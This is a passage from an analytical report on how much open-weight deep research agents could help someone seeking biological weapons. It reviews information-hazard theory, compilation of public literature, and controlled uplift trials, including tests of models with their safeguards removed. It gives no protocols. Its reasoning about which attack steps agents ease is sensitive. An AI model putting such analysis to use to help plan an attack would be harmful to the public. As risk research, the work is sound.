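The chance that a request produces correct help is the chance that the agent answers multiplied by the chance that its answer is right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an open agent answers 60% of dangerous requests and is right half the time, while a proprietary agent answers 3% and is right 80% of the time. The open agent gives correct help on 30% of requests and the proprietary one on 2.4%. When one system refuses nearly everything, a large difference in accuracy hardly affects the comparison.

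Accuracy matters more when the task is long. If a procedure has 20 steps and an error in any of them ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time produces a sound procedure in 36% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 90% of the time does so in 12%. A small gap on exam-style questions can therefore become a large one on a complete protocol, much as GLM-5.2 nearly matches GPT-5.5 on GPQA but falls far behind on PortBench. Users can reduce the effect of these errors by checking sources, asking again or testing a step in the laboratory.

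How well users can spot an agent's errors depends on what they already know. Guerra recalls that the models she tested in her earlier work for the US government answered questions about biological attacks creatively and usefully, "with a lot of confidence". A wrong answer can sound just as confident. An experienced virologist may notice that a step makes no sense, but a novice has little to compare it with. An open agent's mistakes would therefore hold back novices most, at least until they found a person or another model to check the work. Refusal benchmarks don't measure how often that happens. Measuring it requires trials in which people attempt real laboratory tasks with the agent's help.

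## Why might compiling public information add danger?

A deep research agent's report could help someone planning harm even though nearly everything it cites is already public. The combined sources might reveal something that none of them contains alone, or the report might contain nothing new but save its reader work that would otherwise have stopped them.

### Pointing, collecting and adding up

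Much of the vocabulary for this argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises because true information may spread and either cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a well-prepared person can work out. An attention hazard arises without new information, when someone draws attention to an especially potent idea that is already in print.

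Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces a "vast search task" in finding the most effective. Pointing to a few strong options shortens the search, even if each has been public for years. A research agent does this whenever a user asks it to compare methods, because it must decide which ones are worth including. But Bostrom only catalogues possible harms, and leaves open how common or serious they are and how they compare with the information's benefits.

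US secrecy rules include a version of this idea. Section 1.7(e) of Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that meets the usual standards for secrecy and that the items don't reveal individually. An earlier order had the same clause, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that the US Navy told its classifiers to pay more attention to it. The 2009 order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it doesn't restrict a private person who compiles journal articles. The clause shows that security officials take compilation seriously, but it isn't evidence that biology papers become dangerous when combined.

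Some specialists in secrecy reject the idea that compiling public information adds danger. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter written for people who classify documents, argues that if releasing each item does no damage, releasing them all does none either, because any number of zeros adds up to zero. It also argues that an adversary who can get the items can compile them without help. The chapter makes an exception for compilers who add expert judgement, for example by choosing the reliable figures for a technical handbook or by commenting on the sources in a review article. A table of road distances between cities wouldn't qualify, because compiling it takes no expertise.

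The zeros argument works only if the harm of a compilation is the sum of the harms of its parts. A username or a password alone does little damage, but together they open the account. The point about the adversary assumes a capable one. According to the chapter, people classifying information should imagine a highly qualified reader who knows all the related unclassified material. That description fits a foreign intelligence service much better than a novice working alone. For the novice, an agent's report is much closer to a review article than to a table of distances.

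The chapter also concludes that the government should not classify a compilation simply because it took great effort to produce. But with research agents, most of the danger may come from the effort they save.

### New knowledge from old papers

In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson showed with a harmless example that separate papers can together contain knowledge nobody has noticed, which he called "undiscovered public knowledge". Suppose one group of papers shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C. Anyone who reads both can infer that A might affect C, but if the two groups never cite each other, perhaps nobody has made that inference.

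Swanson's A was fish oil and his C was Raynaud's disease, in which cold triggers spasms that cut off blood to the fingers and toes. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) recounts that some papers reported that an ingredient of fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported abnormally viscous blood in Raynaud patients. *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on how similar changes in the blood might help these patients. Together, the articles suggested that fish oil might help Raynaud patients, but no article in either group cited one in the other.

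Researchers at Albany Medical College then tested fish oil in a controlled trial of 32 patients. They concluded that it may improve tolerance to cold, Swanson reported in a letter. *Toward discovery support systems* (Gordon and Lindsay, 1996) later replicated the original discovery and developed a computer-based search method for finding others.

The number of possible connections grows much faster than the literature. A hundred specialties form 4,950 pairs, and two hundred form 19,900. An agent could check far more of these pairs than any person. But after ten years, Swanson and Smalheiser had only seven examples of such connections, and in two of them the literatures already referred to each other. Their software listed words that appeared in the titles of both groups of papers, and an expert had to decide which words were meaningful. Current language models can read the papers as well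 as the titles, so this limit is probably weaker now.

Such a search still produces only a hypothesis. Doctors had to try fish oil on patients to find out whether Swanson was right, and an attacker with a new idea would also have to run experiments. In expert tests, OpenAI's deep research produced no design that was both novel and feasible. OpenAI's High level covers known threats, and for those, the amount of work a compilation saves matters more than whether it suggests something new.

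### Two cases from nuclear history

In 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked two young physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. A third joined a year later. This project, called the Nth Country Experiment, ended in 1967 after about three person-years of work, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2025). The laboratory made the physicists communicate with their supervisors in writing, so that the supervisors' facial expressions could not give them hints.

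Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points out that the heavily censored report on the experiment doesn't say whether the physicists' design would have worked. People nevertheless often cite the experiment as proof that secrecy about weapon design is pointless. The laboratory's own reviewers thought the physicists were too confident about the design's explosive power. Decades later, though, one of the physicists recalled that a senior colleague, James Frank, had compared the likely result to Hiroshima. The National Security Archive has since obtained a briefing in which Frank calls the experiment a success, but censors removed the details needed to check his claim.

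Even if Frank was right, the experiment shows what exceptionally able people can compile. He put the three physicists in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three could have done the same. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime designers had not, so they had already benefited from what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. The experiment did not test how much time a finished compilation would save another group. The physicists also built nothing, and the report estimated that a plant to produce the nuclear material would cost around $60 million and need several hundred people to run it.

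In 1979, the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that Howard Morland had already written. The magazine argued that any diligent reader could find the same material. The government claimed that it could restrict even public information if, when "drawn together, synthesized and collated", it would cause immediate and irreparable harm.

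The judge, Warren (1979), sided with the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. He wrote that Morland had needed enough expertise to recognise what was relevant and ask the right questions, so the article drew on his skill as well as his sources. Warren doubted that it could serve as a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". His example of a blind alley was a French team in the late 1930s that left a simple point out of its equations, an omission that no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

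The article also contained concepts that Warren could not find in public sources. Some of the danger he saw may therefore have come from newly revealed secrets, so the case is a poor test of whether compilation adds danger. His reasoning about time is still useful, because a compilation can be dangerous to release even if its readers would eventually have worked out the same things themselves.

### Which parts of the work does an agent take over?

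Morland and the Livermore physicists did by hand much of what a research agent now does. The table divides that work into five costs.

| Cost | What it involves | Effect of a research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what to look for | turning a goal into questions and specialist terms | large for someone with a clear goal |
| Finding it | searching, opening and reading sources | very large |
| Judging which source is right | spotting errors, outdated methods and missing steps | moderate and unreliable |
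| Fitting the pieces together | making results from different places work as one procedure | probably large, but hard to verify |
| Acting on the result | materials, equipment, practised hands, time | small, mostly advice when something fails |

Jasper Götting of SecureBio sees "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting all the information synthesised and having to search for the pieces. His remark, in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, mainly concerns the effort of finding information. The article's writer, who has a PhD in neuroscience, describes how information can still be hard to use once found. She looked up a half-remembered protein in a public database and couldn't make sense of the results. A chatbot could have explained each term, but she thought doing anything with the information would still have been exhausting.

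An open agent probably makes finding sources easier by about as much as a proprietary one does, since the best open agents score nearly the same on BrowseComp. It probably helps less with judging those sources, because open models trail further on tests of scientific understanding. Bad judgement could even make the work harder. If an agent picks the wrong one of two conflicting papers and writes it up confidently, it leads the reader to try an approach that fails instead of helping them avoid it.

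### How much dual-use material do preprints contain?

An agent can only compile what researchers have published. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to measure how much dual-use material biologists post on bioRxiv, a server for papers not yet peer-reviewed. They collected 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 and kept the 2,361 that contained certain keywords, such as the names of dangerous pathogens. GPT-4.1 scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. It did this three times, and the team flagged every paper that averaged at least 3 across the runs on any criterion.

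That flagged 232 papers. If the rest of the 2,361 contained the same proportion, the total would be about 548, or 1% of the whole collection. The team describes the study as a screening of 52,000 preprints, but most were screened only by keyword search.

The labels are not very reliable. Sharma and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the three runs agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. GPT-4.1's values ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80. The two lowest were for the criteria covering ways of obtaining dangerous agents and details of weaponisation, which are among the most important for misuse.

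A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the same papers an average score of 0.19, while GPT-4.1 gave them 1.16. The scores differ sixfold, so the number of flagged papers probably depends heavily on which model does the scoring. The write-up also contains errors. The team calls one criterion "enhanced transmissibility" in the results but "altered host range" in the definitions, and counts ten criteria on which gpt-oss-120b reached 0.67, although its own figures show five.

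High agreement would not prove that the labels were right, and no large group of human experts checked them. Random papers without the keywords scored close to zero, so the models could distinguish pathogen research from other work. The controls don't show whether the models could make the harder distinction between risky and harmless pathogen research.

The study may also understate what is available, because the models didn't read the methods sections, where papers usually put practical detail. It counts possible ingredients but doesn't combine them. Sharma and colleagues accept that they tested only whether preprints contain such material, not whether a language model could adapt it for people with little expertise or whether those people could then use it.

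### Skills that a report can't pass on

Many scholars of weapons programmes doubt that a lack of information is the main barrier. Frank told officials in the 1960s that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that understanding was much harder to pass on. The National Security Archive connects his remark to a 1995 article by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi on tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons design.

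Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley have made a similar argument about biological weapons. They say laboratory techniques depend on the people who practise them and the organisations those people work in, so a method that works in one laboratory may fail in another that follows the same written instructions. If they are right, a reader could have a perfect report from an agent and still be unable to do the work.

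The objection is weaker for trained people. A biologist who moves into a neighbouring field already has good laboratory skills and may mainly lack knowledge of that field's literature. However, a trained biologist can also do much of the reading without an agent, so the largest gain may go to someone with some training but little knowledge of the subject.

A biological attack requires motive as well as information and laboratory skill. Transformer notes that American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest in modern US history. Most people with the skills evidently don't want to use them this way. This is reassuring about experts, but agents could help people who have the motive and lack the skills.

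Attacks can also fail through poor planning. The Aum Shinrikyo cult made the chemical weapon sarin and used it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it carried out the attack badly and killed far fewer people than it might have. Götting says that this operational side of an attack is less well understood than the laboratory work. An agent might help with planning even if it couldn't teach anyone laboratory technique.

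### Compared with what?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to handle such disputes in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argue that what matters is marginal risk, the risk an open model adds beyond that of existing technology, including search engines and closed models. In their six-step framework, an assessor identifies the threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

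Arguments about compilation often mistakenly treat everything in an agent's report as the agent's contribution. The contribution depends on what the user could have found without that agent. If a recent review article covers the same ground, the agent may have saved its user only a few hours. If no such review exists and every proprietary agent refuses the request, an open agent's contribution could be most of the report. The contribution can also change as open models improve, because users then have better alternatives.

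The framework leaves open how to turn a saving in research effort into a change in risk. That depends on how the steps of a project fit together. Suppose an abstract project has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. Two of the steps are a matter of information, and an agent raises each of them to 90%. The chance of overall success is now:

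0.9² × 0.5³ ≈ 0.101

The overall chance is then 10.1%, or 3.24 times as high, although the agent does not help with the three practical steps. The factor of 3.24 is (0.9 / 0.5)², so it stays the same however hard the practical steps are, but the actual danger changes. If each practical step had only a 5% chance, the agent would raise the overall chance from about 0.003% to 0.010%. Success would remain very unlikely even though the agent had more than tripled the risk.

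Now suppose the weakest step alone decides the outcome. This could happen if every step depended on the same thing, such as the quality of the team, so that a team good enough for the hardest step could manage the others. The overall chance of success would then be that of the weakest step, 50%. Raising the two information steps to 90% leaves the other three at 50%, so the agent doesn't change the overall chance. But if the information steps had started at 20%, the same agent would have raised the overall chance from 20% to 50%.

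Vogel and Ouagrham-Gormley's argument implies that the practical steps are usually what holds projects back. Warren's fear that compiled information would help people avoid dead ends makes sense only if missing information also holds back a fair number of projects. Histories of failed weapons programmes could help settle this if they recorded where each one got stuck, although successful secret programmes would be missing from the sample.

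An experiment could test more directly whether the steps of a task succeed or fail independently, or whether the weakest step decides the outcome. Researchers could give one group complete and correct instructions for a harmless laboratory task and another group ordinary search access, with skilled and unskilled people in both. If the steps are independent, and skilled and unskilled people are equally good at searching, the instructions should multiply the success rate by about the same factor for both. If the weakest step decides, the instructions should help only people whose practical skills are better than their information. Independent failures would also be scattered across the participants, while in the weakest-step model people who failed at an easy step would also fail at the harder ones.

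The researchers would also need to know how often people can try again. Someone with a 50% chance of finding the right information has an 87.5% chance of finding it within three independent attempts. If the agent's user also gets three attempts at each information step, the agent's advantage shrinks from a factor of 3.24 to about 1.3. Repeating a search takes an evening, whereas repeating a laboratory step may take weeks and use up scarce materials. An agent may therefore mostly save time for a patient person but improve the chance of success for someone in a hurry. To separate these effects, a trial would have to record each step and attempt, not only how many people finished the task.

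## How much does a research agent add to what a search engine gives?

Anyone with a search engine can already access most of what a research agent reads. SecureBio's tests of ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI published in the system card, provide the most direct evidence of how much the agent's own searching adds.

Eight members of SecureBio's AI group tested a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. They chose ten questions from World-Class Biology, a benchmark that SecureBio built with highly experienced biologists to measure expertise that few scientists have. All ten depend mainly on literature search, because the answer appears in only one publication or the reader has to assemble it from a particular set of papers. o3 also usually got these questions wrong. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT agent answered four of the ten correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 correct answers over ten runs.

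Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate. Four correct answers out of ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 69%, and a model with o3's average 15% chance of answering each question correctly would get at least four right about one time in 20. The choice of questions also helped the agent. If testers pick questions because o3 fails them, another model of equal ability will tend to score higher than o3 on them because it fails on different questions.

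Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gain, though. SecureBio also picked 15 questions from its virology troubleshooting test that o3 usually failed, and ChatGPT agent failed those too. An accident during testing also suggests this, when the agent began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of a long series of searches. It then scored below o3 on 20 questions from two other SecureBio tests.

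Two SecureBio virologists, with six and ten years of laboratory experience, tested the agent by hand for about ten hours. They found that its citations and links were more accurate than those of earlier models, making obscure publications easier to reach. The agent also handled single requests for background, an experimental design and practical advice better than earlier models did.

These comparisons are all between language models. A patient person with a search engine might have found some of the same papers, but SecureBio didn't measure how many or how long it would take.

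### Days saved and months lost

OpenAI also invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to use the helpful-only agent for three to five hours each and fill in a survey. On average they rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. It did best at retrieving protocols and troubleshooting, where they rated it at about the level of a specialist, and worse when it had to operate other software.

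The experts thought the agent could compress days of research into minutes. They also saw it give wrong details that could set back a person with some experience by months and cost thousands of dollars. If the agent saves three days on each question and one serious, unnoticed mistake wastes three months, that mistake cancels the time saved by thirty good answers. Ordinary searching also leads to mistakes, so only the additional ones should count against the agent, and the sessions had no control group to measure them.

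The experts' opinions are based on only 21 to 35 hours of use in total, but are still informative about who might benefit. The experts expected the largest gains for graduate students and researchers moving in from another field, who have laboratory experience and can judge an answer. They thought an undergraduate with some biology would still lack practical skill and critical judgement. They were most worried about a novice who had resources and was willing to persist.

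### What the novice quizzes can rule out

OpenAI compared ChatGPT agent with search engines in an experiment on people with no background in biology or biosafety. Some were experienced testers of OpenAI's models, and the rest were contractors trained in other technical fields. After at least a day of practice with the agent, each person took two 60-minute quizzes, one with search engines but no language model and one with the agent. One quiz was about abrin, a plant toxin, and the other was about anthrax. The table gives average scores with 95% confidence intervals.

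| Quiz | Search engine only | With ChatGPT agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points |

OpenAI designed the experiment to detect a large effect, which it defined as a Cohen's d of 0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. The published intervals imply standard deviations of about 23 points for abrin and 27 for anthrax, so an effect of 0.6 would be a gain of 14 to 16 points. The observed effects were much smaller:

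d (abrin) ≈ 5.8 / 23 ≈ 0.25

d (anthrax) ≈ −0.9 / 27 ≈ −0.03

OpenAI then tested whether the true effect was greater than 0.6 and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. P-values this high are evidence that the effect was smaller than 0.6, whereas a merely non-significant result could easily come from a small study even if the effect were large. Testing whether the effect was smaller than 0.6 would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01. A large gain is therefore unlikely, though the result for abrin is borderline and the result for anthrax is clearer.

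The 95% confidence interval for the abrin difference runs from about −3 to +15 points, so the agent may have had no effect on scores, or it may have produced a moderate gain, raising them by as much as a third.

The time limit also put the agent at a disadvantage. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions, which left four to six minutes per answer, and OpenAI says a deep research run takes 5 to 30 minutes. Participants could combine questions into one request, but they had little time to check the result or ask follow-up questions.

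The bigger problem is that participants used a pre-release version of the product with its safeguards switched on, so a low score could mean either that the agent lacked the knowledge or that the safeguards blocked it. This was reasonable for OpenAI, which wanted to know whether novices could get dangerous help from the product and calls the exercise a safeguard test. But someone running an open agent without refusals wouldn't face those safeguards. A third group using the helpful-only version would have shown how much help the safeguards blocked.

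### Written tasks from 2024 to 2026

The earliest controlled studies found that language models added little to internet access. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had teams plan an attack on paper, some using only the internet and others using a language model as well. They found no statistically significant difference between the plans. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) gave written tasks to 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Participants with GPT-4 did slightly better than those with only the internet, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Both studies used models that are now about three years old.

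A year and a half later, a similar trial had a different result. In Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. People with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes than the control group. Anthropic attributes the change since RAND's study to better models.

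Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had only 8 to 10 people and that the consulting firm Deloitte graded their plans. It lists no such trial from DeepSeek, Meta or Zhipu AI, which all release open weights. A higher score did not mean that a plan would work. The Stack quotes Anthropic's conclusion that both Claude 4 models made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors".

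The largest gains appear in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI, SecureBio and others. Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, alternated between working with language models and with the internet alone. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming skills, typically did one longer task each under one of the two conditions. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

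Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer with and without models. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The starting point was also close to guessing, because several tests required people to pick out every true statement from a list of 4 to 10. Someone choosing at random would get a list of four right one time in 16.

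On virology troubleshooting, novices with language models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no language model, while novices had up to an hour and a half.

The study comes close to testing a research agent, because participants could use Google's Gemini Deep Research once an hour. They used it in 37.5% of the tasks where they had access to models, but the overall results combine these tasks with the rest. A separate score for these tasks would still be hard to interpret, because participants chose when to use the agent and may have saved it for the hardest questions.

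One task gives better evidence of how much finding the literature helps. For a long virology exercise, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key published paper. The model users' advantage disappeared. They scored 53.4% and the control group scored 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper turned a search task into a reading task. If so, much of the models' benefit on other tasks may come from finding the right source. But only about 15 people did this exercise, a required part of the prompt was missing, and some models refused to help with it.

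This study and the laboratory trial described next both blocked AI summaries in the control group's search results. Ordinary search engines now show these summaries by default for many queries, so the measured uplift may overstate what an agent adds to the search people actually use.

Trials with 2026 models are scarcer. Anthropic ran two for Claude Mythos Preview, one on writing a virology protocol and one on planning a catastrophic scenario. A reader's summary of the model's system card, *Section 2*, gives average scores in the virology trial from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for an agentic version of the model. People helped by Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for those helped by Claude Opus 4.6, but a protocol with four critical mistakes still fails.

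### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such gains carry over to practical work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All participants had four hours of training in using language models, then worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

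The five tasks together stood in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants learned to measure small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a modified virus of a type common in gene therapy, and measured RNA. The organisers told them the goal of each task but gave no protocol. Participants also had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

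The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned for 40.4% and 18.8%, so the trial had far fewer successes than it needed. At the success rate they observed, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

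The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial help, but a fivefold gain looks very unlikely. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports on a forecasting exercise run alongside the trial. Forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

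The clearest benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). The model users also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, more people in the model group had completed all but one of the steps. Models seem to have helped novices get started and get further, even though they rarely helped them finish.

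Two smaller laboratory studies add little evidence. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had eight participants and found no uplift, though everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also a small pilot, asked Los Alamos National Laboratory staff with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a particular peptide.

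The table sets the controlled studies side by side. In each, the comparison group could use the internet without a language model.

| Study | Participants | Task | AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (2024) | teams | attack plan | public models of 2023 | no significant difference |
| OpenAI (2024) | 50 PhD biologists, 50 students | written tasks | GPT-4 | small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic (2025) | groups of 8–10 | acquisition plan | Claude 4, safeguards removed | much higher scores, fewer critical mistakes |
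| OpenAI (2025) | novices, 33–48 per group | timed quizzes | ChatGPT agent, safeguards on | +5.8 and −0.9 points |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 57 novices | eight computer-based benchmarks | models of mid-2025, safeguards on | about 5% to over 17% correct |
| Hong and colleagues (2026) | 153 novices | laboratory work | models of mid-2025, safety classifiers off | 6.6% without, 5.2% with |

### Why the gains shrink at the bench

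The last two rows probably differ because the two kinds of task measure different things. Model quality can't explain the difference, since both studies used models from around the middle of 2025, including o3, which had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, as METR (2026) notes.

On a written test, a model can supply the entire answer, and a person who copies it out gets the model's score. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone beat novices with models on most of the benchmarks, so the people often made the answers worse. Uplift on such tests reflects the model's ability more than what the person learned to do. In a laboratory, the person has to turn the text into actions, and describing cell culture well is not enough.

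Test questions also make the task easier, because an expert has already identified the problem and described it in the right terms. The laboratory participants had to notice that something was wrong, work out what to ask, and judge whether the reply made sense. Those who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

In the DNA assembly task, models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models sent in their first orders sooner than those without, because the models compiled information for them, but their orders were no more likely to be correct. OpenAI's seven experts had feared a similar result.

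Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Watching someone handle cells may teach sterile technique better than a written explanation does. Over the eight weeks, the model users came to see the models as less helpful, while people without access grew more confident that models would have helped them.

The two studies' ratios differ partly because their control groups had different baselines. In the laboratory study, more than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture, so even perfect help could have multiplied that rate by only 1.8. The control group in Zhang and colleagues' study started at about 5%, which left room for up to a twentyfold increase. Comparing the ratios directly therefore makes laboratory uplift look smaller than it might be.

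The laboratory result is also becoming outdated, because models have improved since August 2025 and novices have had another year of practice with them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and note that they didn't test tools built on top of the models. A research agent is such a tool. It would probably help most with choosing a method and finding the materials, and least with handling cells. However, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which a real project would require.

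### Do experts gain more than novices?

Experts may gain more from a model than novices because they can ask precise questions, recognise wrong answers and put right ones into practice. The results of OpenAI's 2024 study are consistent with this. With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for PhD biologists and by 0.25 for students, although neither gain was statistically significant. The seven experts who tried ChatGPT agent also expected people with laboratory experience to benefit most.

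OpenAI made the opposing argument, that experts have less to learn, when it placed o3 and o4-mini below High. Zhang and colleagues found that novices have a great deal to gain on written questions, but they didn't give any experts a language model, so their study can't show which group gains more.

The answer can also depend on the measure. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of completing a task from 5% to 17% and an expert's from 60% to 75% (the expert's numbers are invented). The expert gains more percentage points, 15 against 12, but the novice's odds nearly quadruple while the expert's only double. The expert is still far more likely to succeed, which matters most if one success is enough to cause the harm. But there are many more novices, so a small gain for each could add up to more successes in total.

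Developers' own assessments suggest that the newest models could help experts. Experts who tested Mythos Preview gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4 for uplift, and none gave the highest rating, according to the summary *Claude Mythos Preview*. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its successor, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards. These judgements rely heavily on sessions in which specialists try the model and report what they find. In an outside review of the later Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR observes that most of Anthropic's risk assessment depends on such sessions.

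No published trial appears to have tested experienced biologists at the bench with and without a model. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for researchers to start piloting designs for such trials now, and predicts that they will be substantially harder to run than the novice trial. An experienced biologist may need months on a difficult project before a difference shows. The claim that experts gain more is plausible but still largely untested at the bench, where it matters most.

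### The trial nobody has run

No published study seems to have compared an unrestricted open research agent with ordinary search. Each existing study lacks such an agent, a comparison with ordinary search, or both.

| Study | Research agent | Refusals removed | Search-engine control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's ten questions | yes | yes | no |
| OpenAI's novice quizzes | yes | no | yes |
| Anthropic's planning trial | not described as one | yes | yes |
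| Zhang and colleagues | optional | no | yes |
| Hong and colleagues | no separate group | safety classifiers off | yes |

All the agents in the table are proprietary. Open agents are now nearly as good at finding short answers but worse at writing long reports, so the results may not apply to them.

Researchers could fill this gap without dangerous material by using harmless tasks whose literature is just as scattered and incomplete. Raising a rare orchid from seed might qualify, because the seeds need sterile conditions, different species need different treatment, and the useful advice may be spread over decades of botany papers and growers' newsletters. Specialists would first identify the papers that contain the necessary information and check that no single review covers all of it.

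Harmless tasks also let researchers test the ordinary released version of an open model, without removing its refusals or giving volunteers an unrestricted model. A question about orchids should not trigger a refusal, so the released version will behave much like an unrestricted one. The trial would measure how useful the agent is when it complies, and refusal benchmarks such as SecureBio's already measure how often it complies. The trial would not measure any extra ability that an attacker could add through specialised training, which OpenAI tried to estimate for gpt-oss.

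The trial would need to assign participants at random to at least three groups. One would use a search engine, a second would chat with an open model that can't search, and a third would use the same model in an open research scaffold. Comparing the second and third groups would show what searching and compiling add to the model's own knowledge. A fourth group using a proprietary agent would show how far the open one lags behind. Each group should include both novices and biologists from other fields, and everyone should have several days, since an hour is barely enough for an agent to finish its work.

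For half the tasks, the organisers should give every participant a good review article that gathers the scattered information. If the agent helps by compiling information, its advantage should be large on the tasks without the article and shrink on the tasks with it, as it seemed to in Zhang and colleagues' virology exercise. If the advantage stays the same, the agent must be helping in some other way, perhaps by explaining things.

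Participants would first write a plan. Graders who don't know which group wrote it would count the correct steps and critical mistakes, using a list that the organisers fix in advance. Skilled technicians, also unaware of who wrote the plans, would then carry out a sample exactly as written, to test whether the information is good enough to work when skilled people use it. Some participants would carry out their own plans, to test whether they can use the information themselves. If plans written with the agent succeed for technicians but fail for novices, the obstacle is practical skill, and if they fail for both, the agent's reports are wrong.

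Such a trial has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

participants. For OpenAI's large effect of 0.6 that gives 44 people, close to the numbers in its quizzes. For an effect of 0.3 it gives about 175. Counting only complete successes is worse still. If the agent raised the success rate from 5% to 10%, the trial would need about 430 people per group, which is why graders should also record partial progress.

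The organisers should also decide beforehand how small an effect would be reassuring, and test whether they can rule out a larger one. Because the tasks are harmless, they could publish every question, plan and agent log, which no developer can do with its tests on real threats. Specialists would still have to judge whether the orchid and pathogen literatures are scattered in comparable ways, but they could do that from citation patterns without combining any dangerous content.

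Models change quickly, so one trial won't stay informative for long. GovAI suggests running broadly similar trials every six months, and says the main obstacle is finding people who can organise them well, more than the cost.

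## What protections could work when anyone can run the agent?

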